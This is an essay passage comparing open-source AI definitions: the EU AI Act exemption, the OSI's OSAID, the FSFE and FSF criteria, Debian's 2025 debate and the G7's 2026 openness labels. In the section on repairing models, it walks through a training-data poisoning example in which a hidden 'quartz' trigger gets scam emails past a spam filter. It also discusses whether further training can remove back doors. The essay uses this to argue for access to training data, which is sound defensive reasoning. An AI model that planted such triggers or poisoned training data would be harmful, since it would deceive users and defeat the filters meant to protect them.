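The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the makers of the largest models gain nothing from a free licence. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every training token, which puts Qwen3 8B at about 1.7 × 10²⁴. The exemption matters most for models of roughly this size. Models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations usually don't count as general-purpose models.

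The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions. A provider must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including a limit to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, and a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence fails this standard, and Mistral Large 4's seems to fail too, because it charges those who sell hosting.

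In its guidelines, the European Commission writes that a licence should allow use without any restrictions except those that ensure attribution and the same or comparable terms for later copies. A few paragraphs later, however, it accepts some behavioural restrictions: "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A carefully drafted RAIL might therefore qualify as free and open-source under EU law while the FSFE regards it as proprietary. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

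The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, and the Commission can now impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed other parts of the Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes this amendment as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions.

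### Who benefits from the exemption

In the FSFE's *Policy and EU*, Sander says the organisation worked on the exemption to protect individual developers and their communities. Without it, he argues, a large technology company could build a small project's published program into a product and leave the project with the legal obligations. Emanuilov and colleagues wanted the duties to fall on those who deploy free software and those who profit significantly from it. They praised the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which exempted non-profit organisations and small projects up to the size of a micro-enterprise.

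The exemption for general-purpose models in the final Act depends on the licence and on what the provider publishes, not on the provider's size. It requires much less than Lequertier's test. Kazeeva points out that providers need not publish the training code or detailed information on the data, and she expects the lack of a precise definition to encourage "openish" systems. The exemption, which the FSFE campaigned for, can therefore cover models that count as proprietary under the FSFE's strictest text.

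There is good evidence that companies use the label "open source" too loosely. In a 2024 study whose abstract appears in the OSI forum thread *Interesting research paper*, the linguists Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licensing and documentation. They found that many models described as open source were open-weight at best, and that many providers withheld information about their training data. They conclude that openness has several components and comes in degrees, and warn against judging it by a single feature such as the licence.

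The Act covers more than one feature, but it leaves out most of what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found missing. It does supply part of it by requiring a summary of training content, even for free models. The threat of fines may also discourage the crudest open-washing, because a provider that wrongly relies on the exemption will have failed to prepare required documents. But a provider that prepares them can still advertise a restricted model as open source without breaching these duties.

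## The Open Source AI Definition and where the FSFE stands

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote its definition in a hurry, partly to get ahead of EU regulators. It began discussing open-source AI with developers, researchers and lawyers in 2022 and at first expected to finish in 2025. The OSI says its partners all found this too slow, since regulators might otherwise write a definition without them. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI all support the text, and that some existing systems meet it.

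### How the OSI drafted it

Workshop participants adapted the four freedoms to AI in late 2023. In February 2024, volunteers formed four groups, each studying one system, and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. In the results, training code and weights were "required" and training datasets only "maybe required". The OSI set its cutoff so that datasets were not required, a choice it calls arbitrary. It then had volunteers review 13 systems to see whether a definition without compulsory training data would admit Pythia, a research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama 2, Grok and Phi. It did, although most reviewers gave up because they couldn't find the necessary documents. Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 of the definition, the OSAID, on 28 October.

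The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* cites the vote and the reviews as support for the OSI's view that code matters more than data for modifying a system. This evidence is thin because neither exercise had people try to change a model with its data and then without it. The volunteers gave opinions about components, and the reviews showed that the criterion sorted well-known systems as the OSI had hoped.

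### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's definition has three requirements, all on terms that the OSI approves:

- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings.
- Data information: enough detail about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

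Data information must cover where all the training data came from, what they contain, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, even if the developer can't share some of them. The developer must also list the training data that are public or available from third parties, including for a fee, and explain where to get them. The same rules apply to someone who releases only a file of weights and calls it open source.

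The hospital that keeps its patients' records private could therefore comply with the definition if it also released the weights and described the records in far more detail than a table of averages does. Another hospital could then train a similar model on its own patients' records, but a patients' association could not because it has no records to train on.

The definition is less clear about data that a developer could share but would rather not, such as a company's own customer-service manuals. The text requires only a description of such data, so the company could keep the manuals private. BigDATAwire (2024) read it this way at the time. But in its answers to questions, the OSI lists "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modification and says that open data "must be shared", which would require the company to publish the manuals.

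### The FSFE's part

In her FOSDEM talk in February 2024, Singhal quoted draft 0.0.5 of the definition, then a few days old. She presented its four freedoms as what open AI should mean in practice. She also quoted the draft's preamble, which treats ethical and trustworthy AI as a separate discussion and supports government regulation. Both passages fit the FSFE's view that laws, not licences, should forbid harmful uses. Neither passage concerns training data, and the volunteers had not yet voted on components.

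The FSFE does not appear to have endorsed or rejected version 1.0. None of the titles on its list of AI pages mentions the definition, and the OSI did not name it among the supporters at launch. The FSFE may disagree with the definition, or it may only have had other work, as a small organisation. The nearest thing to a later contribution is an FSFE legal group's feedback on a 2026 proposal by inno3, a French consultancy. inno3 proposed that developers treat the weights inside a free program like compiled code, which nobody can properly modify without the information that produced it. It updated the proposal after the legal group's feedback, but that feedback is not an official FSFE position.

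Any comparison is therefore an inference from the FSFE's other texts. The FSFE and the OSI agree on the four freedoms and on refusing use restrictions, and Lequertier's test and the OSAID both require the training code. But Lequertier also requires free training data, while the OSAID accepts a description of the data. The OSAID requires the weights, which Lequertier treats as an extra. The FSFE's institutional demands are closer to the OSI's, since Sander and Ceballos asked public bodies only for information about the data.

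The OSI reviews licences but leaves it to others to assess AI systems, so the verdicts below on four example releases apply its Open Source AI Definition independently.

| Release | OSAID | Reason | FSFE's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Fails | No training code or data information, and a fee for selling hosting | Fails |
| Qwen3 8B | Fails | Undisclosed data | Fails |
| Olmo 3 32B | Passes | Public code, weights and data | Fails on a strict reading |
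| Comma v0.1 | Passes | Public code, weights and data | Passes, with some doubt about individual texts |

The OSAID and the FSFE's criteria give different results only for Olmo 3. The OSAID does not require each web page's author to have granted a free licence, and the OSI's volunteers passed an earlier OLMo in 2024. They also passed Pythia, which shows how much this difference can matter in practice. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, one of the datasets that rights holders have since forced offline. Pythia's data information still exists, but anyone who wants to retrain the model lawfully must find other text.

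### Data that nobody may share

The OSI's best argument is that the law often lets developers train on data they may not redistribute. EU copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to an article on All Things Open, these exceptions cover training but not redistribution, so a duty to publish datasets could push developers into infringement. For the same reason, Reda's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* defends a description of the data as a workable alternative to open datasets. Privacy law protects medical records, and a text in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. The OSI argues that if open-source AI had to avoid all such data, it would remain a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything.

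FOSS Force quotes the US FSF's position that an application is not free unless "all its training data and the related scripts" respect the four freedoms. The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. The application would still be nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable", according to the FSF statement quoted in the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*.

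A reply in that thread takes this concession as a sign that the two organisations nearly agree, because both deny that training data are source code in the usual sense. They do share that premise. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz said at FOSDEM that the non-software parts of such an application have no equivalent of source code. But they also said that training data should be free and that users need to be able to retrain from scratch. The FSF therefore bases its demand for data on what users must be able to do, not on a definition of source code.

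Both organisations would let the hospital use its model. They disagree about whether a label should depend only on what users can do, or also on whether the developer had a choice about sharing the data. The FSF's answer is easier to apply, because users lack the same abilities whether a privacy law or a business plan keeps the data from them. The drawback is that a hospital that has behaved well will lose grants or legal exemptions if they depend on the label.

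### Is training data the preferred form?

In the Debian thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), one participant says the deciding question is which form of a model is preferred for modification, and reports that several people active in machine learning say it is the weights. Another replies that training data are one of the preferred forms. Both can be right because the preferred form depends on the change. Further training starts from the weights, while correcting mislabelled emails in the training data requires the emails.

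The OSI says in its answers that everyone should have the same rights and ability as the original developers to "fork" a system, meaning to take it in their own direction. It claims that code and data information achieve this, because outsiders then work from the same information. But the original developers also have the data. They can correct the emails and retrain, while outsiders can only read how someone labelled them. A description therefore doesn't meet the OSI's own standard in that case, even if a privacy law causes the inequality.

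The OSI's claim does hold in one situation, when the training data no longer exist, because everybody, including the developer, then starts from the weights. At the 2025 FOSDEM panel *When is an AI system free/open*, Ciarán O'Riordan of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, noted that the data are sometimes gone by the time training ends. But a definition that accepted the weights alone in such cases would reward developers for deleting their data.

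### What people can repair without the data

Some faults can be found without the training data, as when ProPublica measured the disparity in COMPAS from scores and court records alone. Data information would reveal more. The bookkeeper could learn from it whether her spam filter's developers had left out Portuguese mail, but she could not find the batch of mislabelled invoices, because a developer can describe a labelling procedure accurately without knowing where it went wrong.

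Deliberate flaws are harder to fix. Suppose a fraudster slips fifty scam emails containing the word "quartz" into the filter's training data, all labelled legitimate, and training gives "quartz" a weight of −5.0. A message with "winner" and "invoice" scores −1.0 + 2.1 + 1.4 = +2.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "quartz" lowers the score to −2.5, and the message gets through. Further training on the bookkeeper's own mail won't correct the weight if none of that mail contains "quartz", because training changes a word's weight only when the word appears in the training data.

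She can still find the odd number in her short list and delete it, but nobody can do that with a large language model. Further training may disturb a hidden trigger, but nobody can count on that without knowing the trigger. Someone with the training data could search for scams labelled as legitimate, remove them and train again.

A panellist at FOSDEM with a background in security said that further training cannot reliably remove a back door, so developers have to return to an earlier saved version, clean the data and resume training from there. The panellist said this had been shown mathematically and pointed to academic research and articles by large security companies, but named no particular proof. O'Riordan had hoped that changing the weights directly would be enough, because relying on the data looked like a dead end to him. He said he still didn't know whether such changes give users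 enough control.

Access to data is no guarantee either, because few people can search trillions of tokens and a dishonest developer could publish a cleaned dataset. But access does make a search possible, and for small models the search isn't very difficult.

### A definition that few systems meet

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) accuses the OSI of fitting its definition to existing systems. Kühn, who works at Software Freedom Conservancy, says this gave too much influence to companies that would profit from the label. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations instead, because modern language models were still new, whereas the original Open Source Definition came more than a decade after industry had adopted free programs.

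The OSI's records support the first part of his charge. The board required existing examples, and the reviewers checked whether the draft gave the expected answers for Pythia and Llama. The suspicion about companies is weaker, because Llama 2 failed even though two of the eight volunteers in its group worked for Meta. Kühn is also less certain than his criticism suggests. He considers public, freely licensed training sets the ideal, but says he doesn't know whether they are the only way to respect users' rights, and expects the question to take at least ten years to settle.

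Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the compromise in the OSI's launch announcement, warning against insisting on a gold standard that "will not actually be met by any model builder". The Comma models met a very similar standard the following year, so the strict test is hard but possible to meet. The OSAID isn't easy to pass either, as Mozilla's survey of notable releases later showed.

The free software movement has a history of setting standards before products could meet them. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* answers the charge of being unrealistic by noting that nearly all of the movement's proposals seemed unrealistic until they happened. This is a good reason to keep a strict definition as a goal, but it doesn't help an official who must decide this year which models to call open.

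OpenForum Europe supports the definition because of that need. In its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it concedes that parts of the text need more work, but considers it clear enough for the main cases and useful against open-washing. It particularly welcomes having a yes-or-no test. O'Riordan, who had recommended the endorsement to his employer, told the FOSDEM panel that the rule for unavailable data was the weak point and might change drastically. He wanted something to cite in Brussels while Meta was telling the European Parliament that its models were open source.

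Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, replied that Llama's licence is nonfree on any interpretation. She is right, and the older definitions are enough to reject it. The OSAID goes further by rejecting models like Qwen3 8B, whose licence is free but whose data are secret. But a test that required the data themselves would also reject Qwen3, so the OSAID's usefulness against open-washing doesn't depend on the exception its critics dislike.

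### Debian tries to decide

Debian has to answer the question in practice, because its volunteers choose which files go into its operating system. They follow the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the OSI based its original definition. In April 2025, Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had served in the OSI's Llama 2 group, proposed a rule for models under free licences. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model without its original training data or training program would not comply with the guidelines and could not enter "main", the section that makes up Debian proper. The proposal did not settle whether such a model could go into the "non-free" section. According to supporting material from Debian, such models might still satisfy the OSAID.

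Eight developers seconded the proposal, but the discussion soon exposed gaps. A reader comment by geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, describes two. One developer thought the rule required the data themselves to be in main, while another had asked whether a link to outside storage would be enough. Under the first reading, Debian might have to add terabytes of text to main for Comma. The proposal also didn't settle whether public data without a free licence would be acceptable, which is the difficulty with Olmo 3.

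Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May. He considered the text mature but thought that three weeks gave opponents too little time to write alternatives (*General Resolution*, 2025). He said he was optimistic and not giving up (Zhou, *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Hartman withdrew a rival option the same day and regretted that the community had not been ready (Hartman, *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025).

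The withdrawal was a postponement, so neither side can claim Debian's support. That November, in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) told a conference that large language models are too big for Debian to retrain, but that not all AI models are language models. Debian did adopt an AI resolution in August 2026, but it concerns contributors who use generative tools. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that the resolution holds them responsible for whatever they submit.

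### Appeals and scales in 2026

The FSF's criteria were still in progress, with no deadline, when Kooyman and Siewicz presented them in February 2025. The FSF's demands have since become more specific. In March 2026 it announced that the data behind Anthropic's models apparently included a biography of Richard Stallman, to which the FSF holds a copyright and whose licence permits any use. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports the FSF's appeal to share the complete training inputs and the model with every user. The FSF was not suing, but it said that if it took part in such a lawsuit and found its licence violated, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation", according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*.

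The FSF's April statement against RAILs, as quoted by Slashdot, has a similar list: training inputs, settings, the trained model and source code. Like Lequertier, the FSF asks for the data, but it also asks for the weights, which he leaves out.

Governments have meanwhile moved towards graded scales. On 29 May 2026, digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a non-binding set of four labels. "Weights Available AI" covers models with use restrictions, such as Mistral Large 4. "Open Weights AI" covers models with a free licence, such as Qwen3 8B. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and normally the training data, which a description can replace only where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" always requires the data itself. Comma fits the fourth label. Olmo 3 fits the third, and would fit the fourth only if the licence on its data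 collection is enough.

The OSI helped draft these labels. Open Source Initiative (2026) notes that the third broadly follows the OSAID but narrows the exception for data. Under that label, the company with the customer-service manuals would have to release them. The fourth resembles Lequertier's test with the weights added. Critics of the OSAID thus got a separate name for what they want, but many of them think the term "open source" should be reserved for it. O'Riordan had told the FOSDEM panel that he distrusts talk of degrees because he mostly hears it from companies that want to confuse politicians.

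The OSAID has support in Europe as a minimum standard. The French government's digital directorate endorsed it at launch, and the business association APELL (2025) did so in January 2025. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make it a minimum requirement for funding and reward greater openness using graded schemes such as the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. The size of that reward would matter a good deal to the FSFE, which wants publicly funded AI to be free, because a small reward would give developers little reason to replace web text with freely licensed text.

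The supply of such text is growing. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a European discussion of free software and law, mentions Common Corpus 2.5, which its producer describes as about 2.27 trillion tokens of public-domain or permissively licensed text. Even without repeating any source, that is slightly more tokens than the larger Comma model was trained on, but only about 6% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

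Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) proposes that the EU create a public training corpus and a statutory right to share data for scientific research. That right would let researchers exchange datasets they now have to assemble separately, and would shrink the category of data that the OSI calls unshareable. It would not meet Lequertier's test, because a free licence has to permit every purpose, not just research.
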